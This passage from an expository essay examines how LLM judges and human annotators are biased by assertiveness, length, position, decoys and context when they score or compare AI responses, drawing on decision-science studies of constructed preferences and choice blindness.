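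Tripathi and colleagues also tested whether a more assertive tone could raise a chatbot's ranking. They made the answers of the three lowest-ranked chatbots more assertive and ranked all six again. The three rose considerably when judges compared answers, and moved less when judges scored them. The ranking from scores was more stable, but it doesn't look very accurate, because the original scores had placed GPT-4 in the bottom three with GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-13B.

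In another test, Llama 3 models judged sets of three responses, then judged them again after researchers replaced one response. According to Luce's choice axiom, this shouldn't affect the preference between the other two. When the replaced response was last in the list, the preference reversed in 10.5% of cases for the smaller model and 7.1% for the larger. When it was first, the preference reversed in 17.0% and 13.5% of cases. Replacing a response can't cause such reversals when each response is scored separately, because the judge doesn't see the others. The higher rates for the first position suggest that order matters as well as content. Without a measure of how often the models reverse themselves anyway, it is hard to say how much the new response contributed.

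### Resistance to distraction or a coarse scale

Tripathi and colleagues conclude that scoring is more robust to distraction. But a coarse score can also hide a distraction's effect. In a hypothetical case, assertiveness sways a judge by the same amount in both formats. Before rewriting, the better answer leads by between 0 and 1 point on the judge's inner scale, with every gap equally likely. Rewriting the other answer in an assertive tone adds 0.35 points to it on that scale.

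The rewritten answer now moves ahead of the other answer in 35% of pairs, flipping those comparisons. Its average lead in those pairs is 0.175 points, so if the judge has to round its scores to whole numbers, the rounded scores have a 17.5% chance of differing. The rewritten answer therefore gets the higher score in only about 6% of all pairs (35% × 17.5%). Rounding alone can produce a gap as large as the one between 35% and 9%.

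The judges' actual scores were in principle finer than a seven-point scale, because the researchers averaged the seven possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge gave it. Such averages would rarely match exactly, but most did on the first dataset, so either the judges put nearly all their probability on one score or the scores were rounded.

The first dataset also favours a method that ties easily, because the paired responses were equally good by design. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows that such a method can miss real differences that the same judge can often detect in a direct comparison. GPT-5 judged 7,000 pairs both by scoring the responses and by comparing them. It could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values. Its scores tied in 59.8% of pairs, while its comparisons tied in 3.9%. Where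 the scores tied but a reference label favoured one response, the comparisons picked that response 78.5% of the time.

Other studies of AI judges had similar results. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) adjusted a model to emphasise particular values. The adjusted model had win rates of 55% to 65% in the judge's comparisons, but the judge's scores from 0 to 10 hardly reflected the change. *WebDevJudge* (2025) tested AI judges on web development, and their comparisons agreed with the reference preferences more often than their single-answer grades did.

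Comparisons can also produce a winner when two answers barely differ. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that two GPT models gave nearly equal scores to both answers in many pairs, yet picked a winner when comparing them and often picked the other answer when asked again. Some of the flips on MT-Bench may have been this kind of instability.

The best evidence that scoring resists distraction comes from another part of the study by Tripathi and colleagues. They took responses that broke one, two or three of the formatting instructions, made them assertive, and set them against a response that followed all three. Before this change, the two larger judges generally identified the compliant response by both scoring and comparison. Afterwards, their comparisons became much less accurate, particularly when the assertive response had broken only one or two instructions, while their scores remained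 about as accurate as before. If assertiveness had raised the scores as much as it swayed the comparisons, it should have closed some of the gaps between scores and made them less accurate too. A coarse scale therefore probably doesn't explain the whole difference between the formats, though this test covered only two judges and one distracting feature.

A fair test would use the same responses, judge and criterion for pairwise comparison and separate scoring, and would start from pairs that were equally close in both formats. It would also treat ties the same way in both, use scores fine enough to register small changes, and include neutral paraphrases as a control. Asking for separate scores with both responses in view would help show whether it matters that judges see the responses together or that they choose between them instead of scoring them.

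The researchers could then measure the effect of tone by the number of broken instructions it offsets. If an assertive tone offset half a broken instruction in scores and two in comparisons, the comparison would have increased the weight of tone. If it offset the same number in both, the comparison would only have revealed an existing influence. Because this measure is a ratio within each format, scores and comparisons wouldn't need a common unit.

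### Whether people are distracted too

People also respond to assertiveness, even when they score answers rather than compare them. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed language models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. They asked crowdworkers to mark factual errors in the answers and to look facts up online, and checked a smaller set themselves.

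| Style of answer | Answers where crowdworkers marked a factual error | Answers where the researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive answers contained the most errors, but crowdworkers marked the fewest in them. Other crowdworkers rated overall quality from 1 to 5, and their ratings rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68). Ratings also rose with length, until the longer answers became repetitive. Assertiveness may not have caused the higher ratings, since better answers may also sound more assertive.

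Hosking and colleagues showed crowdworkers two answers at a time but asked for a separate score for each. Scoring the answers separately clearly didn't keep the workers from being distracted. But nobody judged an answer alone, so the study can't show whether seeing a second answer made the distraction worse.

The most direct evidence on length comes from *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), in which lawyers judged AI-written legal work designed to be excellent, good or intermediate. The better version was also longer in 99.3% of the pairs they compared. The researchers then kept the excellent versions and generated new versions of the weaker ones that were longer. Twelve of the lawyers compared 300 of these altered pairs. They had preferred the excellent version in 70.3% of the original pairs, but preferred it in only 43.7% of the altered pairs, where it was shorter.

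If being longer helps a version as much as being shorter hurts it, then on these figures the excellent version would win 57% of the time at equal length. About two thirds of its original advantage would then be associated with length. The longer versions may have contained more useful analysis, so this isn't necessarily bias. But the amount of extra length made little difference. In the original comparisons, lawyers chose the better version 64.0% of the time when the gap in length was in the smallest quarter and 65.7% when it was in the largest. They may have responded mainly to which version was longer, perhaps because even a small difference in length is easy to see side by side.

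Yang and colleagues also collected scores against detailed criteria for the same tasks, but they tested reversed lengths only on comparisons. The scores might have shifted just as much in the same test.

Speech recordings offer a cleaner example of an irrelevant difference, because researchers can make a clip louder without changing anything else. Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, found that listeners favoured the louder clip 61% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. Five AI judges favoured it 58% of the time on average. One of those judges gave the loud and quiet clips identical scores when it rated them separately.

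Listeners didn't share all of the AI judges' preferences. When two clips had the same meaning but one used richer wording, the judges favoured the richer clip 71% of the time. Listeners favoured it 55% of the time, which could have been chance. The human sample was small, with 15 listeners and only 12 pairs that differed in loudness, and no listener scored clips separately.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have added an irrelevant feature to AI responses and had people judge the same responses both alone and in pairs. The difference between 35% and 9% is therefore a finding about AI judges. Human annotators may behave differently, partly because they seem readier to call a tie. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), people called a tie in 22% of their ratings, while two AI judges did so for 0.6% and 7.4% of pairs. Annotators who can call a tie may disregard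 a slightly more confident tone, but many interfaces don't offer that option.

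## How the other option and the order of viewing affect a choice

An assertive tone might help a response against almost any alternative, because the tone is part of the response itself. Other effects depend on which response it is compared with, which of the two the annotator reads first, and what she judged beforehand. For example, the same answer about mortgages can look thorough next to a sketchy answer but thin next to an expert's.

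### Anchoring and contrast

Anchoring keeps a judgement too close to a reference value the judge has in mind, while contrast moves it away from the surrounding items. Simonson and Tversky illustrate contrast in *Choice in Context* (1992) with a circle that looks large among small circles and small among large ones. An annotator who has just read an excellent answer would score a middling one too high under anchoring and too low under contrast.

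People who run listening tests use "anchoring" more loosely. *Expanding and Analyzing ODAQ* (2025), which analyses audio quality ratings, uses the word where "contrast" would be better, to describe listeners who held rigidly to a known reference and so scored a moderately muffled clip almost as low as a badly muffled one.

*SAM Audio* (Shi, Tjandra and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect in evaluating a Meta system that extracts one sound, such as a barking dog, from a recording. Annotators heard two systems' outputs for the same recording side by side. They scored each from 1 to 5 on how much of the requested sound it contained, how much other sound leaked in, how faithful it was to the original, and how good it was overall. They also said which output they preferred.

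Shi and colleagues report that outputs received lower scores when paired with better ones. They don't say how much lower, but because of this effect they relied on win rates and score differences instead of average scores.

Having to answer the preference question also widened the gap between annotators' two scores by about 0.15 points on average. Annotators who did both tasks agreed with each other more than those who only scored or only chose. Shi and colleagues see this as a gain in sensitivity for close pairs. It could also reflect a wish to look consistent, since someone who has to name a winner has a reason to give it the higher score.

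Shi and colleagues asked for a preference every time because they suspected that annotators who faced the question only after a tie would avoid ties to save themselves work. They didn't test this. (Their printed instructions are less strict, since they mention the question in connection with tied scores and allow the answer "Can't decide".)

Scoring outputs side by side narrowed the confidence intervals for differences between systems by up to 20% compared with scoring them one at a time. Because an interval's width shrinks with the square root of the number of judgements, a 20% reduction means that the same precision needs roughly a third fewer judgements, close to the 30% saving that Shi and colleagues estimate. Thurstone's correlation probably explains this, since an annotator's mood affects both scores and cancels out in the difference. But side-by-side scoring took about two minutes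 per item, compared with one minute for a plain comparison.

### When a shift changes the winner

Contrast can lower one score and raise the other without changing which response wins. Suppose A is better than B by *g*, and contrast shifts the judge's impression of each response away from the other by a fraction *k* of that gap. The impression of A rises by *kg* and that of B falls by *kg*, so the gap grows to (1 + 2*k*)*g* and A wins more clearly. If anchoring instead pulls each impression towards the other by the same fraction, the gap shrinks to (1 − 2*k*)*g*, and A still wins as long as *k* is below one half.

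The winner can change when contrast affects some qualities more than others. In this hypothetical pair, contrast moves each response's completeness by half the gap between them and leaves friendliness alone:

| Response | Friendliness | Completeness alone | Total alone | Completeness beside partner | Total beside partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4 | 10 | 3.25 | 9.25 |
| B | 4 | 5.5 | 9.5 | 6.25 | 10.25 |

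Doubling the weight of completeness would give B the same one-point lead. Choices alone are therefore not enough to distinguish contrast on a single quality from the change of weights in the evaluability hypothesis.

The winner can also change if the two responses make each other look worse by different amounts, or if the contrast mostly affects whichever response the annotator reads second.

### Which response comes first

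A position effect is an advantage that an item gets from its place on the screen or in a sequence, regardless of its content. People tend to favour the middle item even among identical ones, such as products on a supermarket shelf, according to research cited by Stewart, Chater and colleagues in *Prospect Relativity* (2003). *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), a study of how preferences differ between text and audio, found that people who heard AI responses in sequence gave more weight to the latest one, which is called a recency effect. It recommends balancing the order of responses and collecting finer ratings than a win or loss. Recency may matter less for text, since an annotator can look back at the first answer.

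Position is easy to add to the Bradley–Terry model. If *b* is the advantage of the favoured position, A wins with probability *L*(*s*_A − *s*_B + *b*) when A is there and *L*(*s*_A − *s*_B − *b*) when B is. With A ahead by 0.5, different values of *b* give these shares:

| Position advantage *b* | A's share in the favoured position | A's share in the other position | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 62% | 62% |
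| 0.4 | 71% | 52% | 62% |
| 2 | 92% | 18% | 55% |

Shi and colleagues randomised the order of the responses for every item, which gives each response the favoured position about half the time. The better response then still wins more than half the time on average, however large the position effect *b* is. But a large *b* pulls its win rate towards 50%, so the fitted gap between the responses is too small.

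Random order also can't correct an individual judgement, although it turns a systematic bias into noise. Most pairs in a reward model's training data are judged only once, and in the last row of the table, A would lose 82% of the time when it was in the worse position. To find out which judgements depend on position, developers would have to show the same pair in both orders, which doubles the cost.

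Some order bias can remain even when each pair is shown equally often in both orders. A response with a memorable ending might gain 0.6 from being read last, while the other response would gain only 0.2. Averaged over both orders, the memorable response keeps an advantage of 0.2. Contrast effects also remain, because each response is still compared with the same alternative.

### What earlier pairs leave behind

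An annotator's choice can also depend on pairs she has already judged. Simonson and Tversky tested this by having students choose between computers that differed in memory and price. In the first three pairs, an extra kilobyte of memory cost $4 for about half the students and 50 cents for the rest. All the students then saw the same two pairs, in which an extra kilobyte cost $2. Of those who had first seen the $4 price, 52% chose the computers with more memory, compared with 18% of those who had first seen the 50-cent price.

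Seeing a single earlier pair was enough to change people's choices. In another experiment on choosing between computers, 62% chose the one with more memory after seeing a pair in which extra memory was expensive, compared with 32% after seeing a pair in which it was cheap.

Simonson and Tversky call this tradeoff contrast: people judge an exchange rate between two qualities by comparing it with other rates they have seen. They concede that this could be sensible for the computers, because students may have learned from the earlier pairs what memory usually costs. They find it harder to justify for gifts of cash and coupons for books or CDs. Someone who is just willing to give up $10 for a coupon learns nothing about the coupon from other gifts. In the later pairs, a coupon cost $10 of cash. Students who had first seen pairs in which a coupon cost $5 chose the gift with more cash 73% of the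 time, while those who had first seen a cost of $15 did so 47% of the time.

Annotators may do something similar with length and completeness. If each extra paragraph in the earlier pairs added several useful points, an answer that uses an extra paragraph to add only one will look long-winded. Shuffling the queue stops any one system's answers from always following pairs that make them look better, but the typical trade-off between length and completeness in the queue still affects all the judgements. Annotators might therefore choose differently between the same two answers in another dataset.

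### Adding a third option

Much of the research on context and choice compares what people choose from two options with what they choose from three. Take a response A that scores 8 for friendliness and 4 for completeness, and a response B that scores 4 and 8. What a third response does to the contest between A and B depends on where it lies:

| Effect | Friendliness and completeness of the third response | How it relates to A and B | Expected result |
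|---|---|---|---|
| Attraction | 7 and 3 | Worse than A on both, friendlier than B | A gains on B |
| Compromise | 10 and 2 | Makes A the middle option | A gains on B |
| Similarity | 7.5 and 4.5 | Much like A, but not clearly better or worse | A loses ground to B |

Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, discovered the attraction effect with 153 business students and six kinds of product. One choice was between a six-pack of beer at $1.80 with a quality rating of 50 and one at $2.60 with a rating of 70. To favour the cheaper beer, the researchers could add a decoy at the same price but with a rating of only 40. Across all the products, adding a decoy raised the favoured option's share of choices by an average of 9.2 percentage points, although only about 2% of people chose the decoy.

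The effect was weaker within individuals. Two weeks later, 93 of the students chose again without the decoys, and the share choosing the favoured option fell from 56% to 53%. Huber, Payne and Puto suspected that many students had repeated their earlier answers.

According to range-frequency theory, the expensive beer's 20-point lead in quality may seem smaller because the decoy stretches the range from 20 points to 30. If so, a decoy rated 30 should have worked better than one rated 40, but extending the range further made no difference. Huber, Payne and Puto also considered that people might compare options two at a time. The cheap beer is clearly better than the decoy, so someone who wants to avoid a hard choice can choose it without comparing it with the expensive beer.

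Simonson demonstrated the compromise effect in 1989. In one experiment, which Simonson and Tversky also describe, people chose between two calculator batteries. The first lasted 12 hours and had a 2% chance of corroding, and the second lasted 14 hours and had a 4% chance. Some people also saw a third battery that was unavailable.

| Unavailable battery | Chose 12 hours, 2% | Chose 14 hours, 4% |
|---|---|---|
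| None | 57% | 43% |
| 10 hours, 0% | 66% | 34% |
| 16 hours, 6% | 40% | 60% |

Each battery did better when it was the middle option. Simonson and Tversky found the same effect with cameras. People chose a $170 camera and a $240 camera equally often, but when the researchers added a $470 model, 22% chose the $170 camera, 57% the $240 one and 21% the $470 one.

The similarity effect goes back to papers Tversky published in 1972. Suppose a listener is equally happy with a recording of a Beethoven symphony and one of a Debussy suite, and a shop adds a second recording of the same symphony. Luce's choice axiom predicts that each recording will get a third of her choices. It seems more likely that the two Beethoven recordings will split half of her choices and the Debussy will keep the other half. Davis-Stober, Marley and colleagues, in *An Illustrated Guide to Context Effects*, note that Tversky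 predicted that each of the two similar options would be chosen less often when the other was available, but that much of his evidence showed this for only one of them.

They also point out that the predictions can conflict. The response with scores of 7 and 3 is both a decoy for A and similar to A, so A should gain under the attraction effect and lose under the similarity effect. The original attraction study found that the similar option gained, but nobody can predict the outcome from the scores alone.

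### Where the effects disappear

Most demonstrations of the attraction effect describe every quality with a number. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) ran 19 studies in which people could instead taste a drink, look at a photograph or recognise a film title. None showed an attraction effect. Sometimes the decoy made people less likely to choose the option it resembled. When the researchers added a watered-down grape drink, the share choosing grape Kool-Aid over cherry fell from 53% to 39%, though the drop narrowly missed statistical significance.

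Two further experiments changed only how the chance of winning was shown, either as a percentage or as the shaded part of a wheel. People chose between gambles, such as a 73% chance of $197 and a 28% chance of $516, with or without a decoy that was worse than the riskier gamble.

| Experiment | Display of the chance | Chose the riskier gamble, no decoy | Chose the riskier gamble, with decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
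| First | Number | 14% | 28% |
| First | Wheel | 24% | 26% |
| Second | Number | 21% | 37% |
| Second | Wheel | 34% | 35% |

People had little trouble reading the wheels. In a third experiment, their average estimates of the shaded areas were within two percentage points of the actual areas. Frederick and colleagues suggest that people need numbers to make the comparisons behind the effect, such as working out how much each extra unit of quality costs.

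Other studies also find these effects but suggest that they are fragile. Castillo replicated the attraction effect for gambles with real incentives, though it was smaller. *Where are the context effects?*, a meta-analysis of 23 papers with 29,538 observations, concludes that attraction, compromise and similarity all reliably change how often the original options are chosen relative to each other. More surprisingly, attraction and compromise only weakly changed an option's total share.

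The layout of the options also affects choice. Spektor, Bhatia and Gluth (2021), in *The elusiveness of context effects in decision making*, review experiments that presented the same numbers in different table layouts. When each option had its own row, people showed attraction and compromise effects and a reversed similarity effect. When each option had its own column, the similarity effect appeared, the compromise effect reversed and the attraction effect nearly vanished. Limiting people's time also weakened the attraction and compromise effects. Hayes, Holmes and Trueblood (2024), in *Attribute commensurability and context effects in preferential choice*, found in two experiments with 954 adults that the format of the numbers also changed which effects appeared.

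Chatbot answers resemble the drinks and photographs more than the beers, because annotators don't see a score such as "completeness 4" above each response. Decoy effects in ordinary annotation are therefore probably smaller than the classic studies suggest. They might be larger if the interface displayed a score for each quality.

### From three options back to two

A pairwise comparison has no third response on the screen to act as a decoy. A third response can have an effect only if the annotator remembers it from an earlier trial, or if the interface asks her to rank several responses at once. Four ranked responses yield six pairs for training, and she judges each pair with the other two responses in view. AI judges that saw three responses at once changed some of their preferences when researchers replaced one of the responses.

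Ranking should remove the simplest form of one of the three effects, in which two near-identical answers split the votes for first place. In a full ranking, judges can place the two next to each other, above or below the third answer, so the pairs taken from that ranking don't penalise either for resembling the other.

Stewart and colleagues compared the influence of options on offer with that of earlier trials, using gambles. In one experiment, 91 students each chose a single gamble to play for real money. The full list ran in ten even steps from a 50% chance of £50 to a 95% chance of £5. Some students saw all ten gambles, some saw only the five riskiest, and some only the five safest. (The payouts were scaled down to at most £2.)

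If students had a fixed taste for risk, those with a shortened list should have chosen the option closest to the gamble they would have chosen from the full list. Of the 30 students who saw all ten gambles, 19 chose a 70% chance of £30 or something safer. About 63% of students with the risky half should therefore have chosen the 70% gamble, the safest on their list, but only 5 of 31 (16%) did. Similarly, about 67% of students with the safe half should have chosen the riskiest gamble on their list, but 8 of 30 (27%) did.

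Students spread their choices within each of the two short lists in much the same way, and there was no significant evidence that they considered how risky a list was overall. They seem to have judged each gamble's risk relative to the others in its list.

The same pattern appeared when students in another experiment priced gambles such as a 60% chance of £400. One group picked from four amounts below the average that other students had named freely, and the other group picked from four amounts above it. Both groups spread their answers over the four amounts in similar proportions, whereas people with fixed values would mostly have picked the highest of the low amounts or the lowest of the high ones. The effect also occurred in a version with real money, in which an honest valuation was the best strategy.

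Stewart and colleagues call this prospect relativity ("prospect" is a technical word for a gamble). The gambles a student had just seen had much less influence. When 14 students priced 100 gambles one after another, the value of the previous gamble helped to predict only one student's prices. In an experiment on choices, 35 students saw shared trials mixed with filler trials, and the fillers were designed to make the gambles in the shared trials look either attractive or unattractive. Students took those gambles 53% of the time with the first kind of filler and 47% with the second, a difference small enough to be chance. Pooled data from other experiments showed a reliable effect of the previous trial, but it was only about two percentage points.

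Carry-over was therefore small for gambles and large for Simonson and Tversky's computers and gifts. Familiarity with money can't fully explain the difference, because the gifts included cash. Perhaps people had a firmer idea of how to trade chances against winnings than of how to trade coupons against dollars. In the later study with 728 people, earlier sums of money did not change choices between gambles, which is consistent with Stewart and colleagues' results. Annotators have no standard rate for trading friendliness against completeness, so they may be more like the students who traded coupons against dollars.

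### Comparing one quality at a time

When two responses are side by side, an annotator can compare them one quality at a time without forming an overall impression of either. Tversky argued in 1969 that this can lead to cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Suppose the annotator looks at completeness first and chooses the more complete response if the gap is at least 2 points. If the gap is smaller, she treats the responses as equally complete and chooses the friendlier one.

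| Response | Completeness | Friendliness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 |
| B | 6 | 5 |
| C | 7 | 3 |

A and B differ by only 1 point of completeness, so she chooses A, which is friendlier. She chooses B over C for the same reason. But C is 2 points more complete than A, so she chooses C over A. Each answer beats one of the others and loses to the other, even though she followed the same reasonable-looking rule every time. This happens because the two 1-point differences she ignored add up to a 2-point difference, which is large enough to change her choice.

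A cycle can also arise without any threshold if people count the qualities on which each option wins, a possibility that Huber, Payne and Puto mention. If the first response scores 3, 1 and 2 on three qualities, the second scores 2, 3 and 1, and the third scores 1, 2 and 3, then the first beats the second on two qualities, the second beats the third on two, and the third beats the first on two. Single ratings can't produce such a cycle, because three numbers always have a consistent order.

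Tversky tested his idea with gambles in which a slightly larger prize came with a slightly smaller chance of winning. Several participants chose the larger prize when the chances were nearly equal and the better chance when the difference was obvious, which produced cycles. However, he had selected the participants because they seemed prone to this pattern in a preliminary session, so the experiment showed that such cycles can happen but did not measure how common they are.

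Later researchers asked whether the data require a cycle. A person may have a consistent order at any given moment but a different one next week. Over many repeated choices, she could then prefer A to B, B to C and C to A two thirds of the time each, just as a divided group of annotators can. But any consistent order can include at most two of those three preferences, so the three percentages can't add up to more than 200%. Someone who follows the completeness rule and slips up 10% of the time would reach 270%.

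Researchers call this limit the triangle inequality. Davis-Stober and colleagues describe a 2011 study by Regenwetter and colleagues that tested it on 18 people and found strong evidence that one of them violated it. A stricter analysis of part of the same data found moderate evidence that this person's choices did not come from changing but consistent preference orders, and mild evidence of the same for one other person. A 2020 experiment that also included larger sets of options found strong evidence against such orders for 4 of 141 people.

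Cycles that only a cyclic rule can explain therefore seem to be rare, but the tests are lenient. Suppose someone chooses A over B 65% of the time, and B over C and C over A equally often. These percentages add up to 195%, which is under the limit of 200%, so she passes whether she switches among three rankings or carelessly applies one cyclic rule.

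## Preferences formed while answering

An annotator may never have considered what she wants from an answer about mortgages until someone asks her. If she works it out only then, a difference between her answers in two formats doesn't mean that either format distorted a preference she already had.

### Constructed preferences

Slovic borrows a story about three baseball umpires from Tversky and Thaler to introduce the idea that people form preferences while answering. One umpire calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." People might likewise report an existing preference with some error, know it exactly, or create a preference by answering. Slovic thinks the experiments best fit the third possibility.

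A constructed preference can be systematic. Slovic gives figures for one pair of bets from the Las Vegas study, in which casino patrons both chose between bets and priced them. One bet offered an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and the other a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79, and both carried a possible loss. The gamblers chose the two bets about equally often, but about 88% of them put a higher price on the long shot. The figure was 87% among those who had chosen the safer bet, so for this pair, a gambler's choice barely helped predict the prices.

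The compatibility principle predicts the direction of the mismatch. When researchers replaced the money with prizes such as cinema passes and restaurant dinners, preference reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

Economists tried to make the reversals disappear by raising the stakes, allowing people to say they were indifferent, and even running the sessions themselves. Slovic reports that they succeeded only in markets where people repeated the task, received feedback and paid harsh penalties for inconsistency. So people can learn to answer consistently, but annotators rarely work under those conditions. It is also hard to tell whether the penalties led people to discover a preference they already had or to form a new one.

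### Answers without an opinion

The political scientist Philip Converse studied Americans who had answered the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. He found that on several issues their earlier answers were a poor guide to their later ones. In 1964 he proposed that some people held firm opinions and the rest answered more or less at random. Researchers now call these near-random answers non-attitudes. People may give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

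If Converse was right, anyone who switched sides between the first two interviews was guessing, so that person's second answer should not help predict the third. This was almost exactly true for a question about electric power and housing, and roughly true for the others.

Suppose that 40% of people have a firm opinion and 60% toss a coin each time they are asked. Between two interviews, 30% of people will switch sides. The other 70% will give the same answer twice, but three in seven of them will have been guessing. Asking a question twice therefore identifies only half of the guessers.

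Other political scientists objected in the 1970s that a person can have an opinion and still answer differently on different days. After allowing for this, they concluded that Converse had greatly underestimated how many people had opinions.

A constructed preference contains some information about what the annotator values, because she builds it from real considerations, such as the friendly tone or the missing fee, whereas a non-attitude contains none. The two should also behave differently when a researcher repeats a question. An annotator who constructs her preference may change her answer only when the question's form changes, because the same form makes the same features stand out. An annotator with no opinion should waver even when the question stays the same. In practice the patterns overlap, since different considerations may occur to the same person on different days.

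### Sorting inconsistent ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues turn this distinction into a classification of annotators' answers:

| Category | What lies behind the answer | Typical sign | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | Large changes when the same item comes up again | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A view put together from whatever stands out | Changes with the wording | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
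| Measurement artifact | Confusion or inattention | Scores that make no sense for the item | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | A real view, perhaps not fully formed | The same answer at different times and in different wordings | Use it for training |

A researcher can test an annotator's consistency by asking the same question later, rewording it, reversing the order of the responses, or checking whether answers to related questions fit together. These tests can't detect when annotators understand the task differently from one another. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, each may still answer consistently.

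For the test over time, Ghafouri and colleagues used the dataset that Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). Participants talked with chatbots and scored up to four responses at once by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect". The software recorded the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which one person had given scores at least 15 points apart to the same response, from the same model, to the same prompt. One person scored the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, at 10, 50 and 100.

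The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. In one of the constructed preference cases, a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model received scores of 87 and 54. A reader could see that answer as either balanced or evasive.

All 44 cases were selected because they were inconsistent, so these figures don't show how common non-attitudes are among annotators' answers in general. The classification also depended on the researchers' judgement of the content. They counted the greeting as a non-attitude because they couldn't think of a preference that would explain such different scores. But the participant may have seen the greeting next to different responses each time, and it could deserve a high score beside a broken reply and a low one beside a livelier greeting.

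The rewording test used data from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated how harmful 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues picked three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent. In 16.7% of cases, the same person's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points. The figure was 5.0% for two innocuous questions about executives at Goldman Sachs and 24.2% for two requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. The average ratings of the two reactor requests also differed by 15 points, so the variation wasn't only random error.

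### Removing inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the most inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of the prompts in the second dataset. They simulated panels of five annotators and took a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above or below 50. They then compared panels drawn from all the annotators with panels drawn only from the more consistent or less consistent half.

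The label changed for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) when the panels came from the consistent half, and for 11 when they came from the inconsistent half. The published 18.6% seems to be the sum of the two counts, 28 out of 150, so removing inconsistent annotators probably changes closer to 11% of the labels.

"Inconsistent" also has an unusual meaning in this analysis, because the measure compares a person's ratings of different prompts rather than repeated answers to the same one. It divides the spread of a person's ratings across prompts on one theme, such as self-harm, by the spread among the same number of that person's ratings picked at random. But Li and colleagues wrote their prompts to range from benign to clearly harmful. Someone who rates every self-harm prompt at about 85 will therefore look more consistent than someone who gives 20 to a question about prevention and 95 to a request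 for instructions, even though the second person may have read the prompts more carefully.

This could help explain why the consistent half gave harm ratings that were 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret that gap as a sign that inconsistency makes judgements more permissive. It could also mean that people who treat a whole theme as dangerous give high ratings with little spread.

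Li and colleagues also chose prompts that were likely to divide people, so labels should change more easily than in ordinary data. Splitting the annotators at random would show how many labels change even when the groups don't differ in consistency.

All of these data are ratings, and nobody chose between two items. In the chatbot study, people scored responses with other responses in view, and in the harm study they rated prompts without any AI responses. The results show that scores can vary with time and wording within one format, but they do not show whether comparisons would have been steadier or produced a different order.

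### Swapped choices

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) recruited fifty participants online and had each choose the better AI response in 20 pairs. After half of these choices, participants saw a new page with only the response they had chosen and were asked for a reason. On four trials per person, however, the page showed the rejected response under a heading that identified it as the participant's choice.

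Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%. The method comes from a 2005 experiment in which people chose between photographs of faces and missed 87% of the swaps. Wu classified the reasons that people gave after a swap:

| Written reason | Share of the 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| Objected that this was the wrong response | 9.0% |
| Fitted the response originally chosen | 34.5% |
| Fitted the response shown after the swap | 21.0% |
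| Too vague to fit either | 35.5% |

Participants noticed some of the 91% of swaps that they did not object to. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant wrote that the page displayed the wrong response, so criticising the response did not count. In a questionnaire afterwards, nine people who had never objected described the manipulation. Paid workers who suspect a glitch may prefer to carry on without reporting it.

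When an annotator really doesn't notice a swap, this is evidence of weak memory or weak commitment, but it doesn't prove that her first choice was arbitrary. She may have had a good reason for the choice and then forgotten which of two unfamiliar texts she picked, especially if she relied on the page to record it. Among the reasons specific enough to trace, 69 fitted the original choice and 42 fitted the swapped response. Many participants had apparently retained part of their first judgement even though they didn't object to the swap.

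Showing people the same pair again would better test whether their first choice was arbitrary, but Wu leaves this to future work. The participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels on 56.1% of pairs, not far above chance. Either guessing or differences in taste could produce such low agreement.

The swap also leaves the training data untouched, since the annotator has already clicked on her choice by the time she sees the wrong response. (Wu's separate experiments with corrupted labels test what happens when wrong labels do enter the data.)

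Some earlier studies that Wu cites are better evidence that people construct preferences. In one, researchers swapped the faces people had chosen for others, and people's later choices moved towards the faces they believed they had chosen. In another, researchers secretly reversed people's answers to a political survey, and their voting intentions shifted. In both studies, a false record of a choice helped to create a preference. Something similar could happen to annotators who have to justify their choices, but Wu's experiment didn't test this. It also didn't include ratings, so it can't show whether people are more committed to a score than to a choice.

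### Changing how people compare

The most direct evidence that a researcher can shift people's comparisons comes from *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, by Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues. Participants learned a simple computer game in which a van gains and loses points as it crosses a grid to a destination. The researchers taught everyone how many points each event was worth, so they knew what the participants were supposed to value. The participants then compared pairs of short paths.

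Even with fixed values, a person can sensibly compare two paths in more than one way. One path might score three more points so far but leave the van six moves further from the destination, when each move subtracts a point. That path is better on what the researchers call partial return, which counts only the points scored so far, but worse on regret, which is how far the path has reduced the best total the van could still reach.

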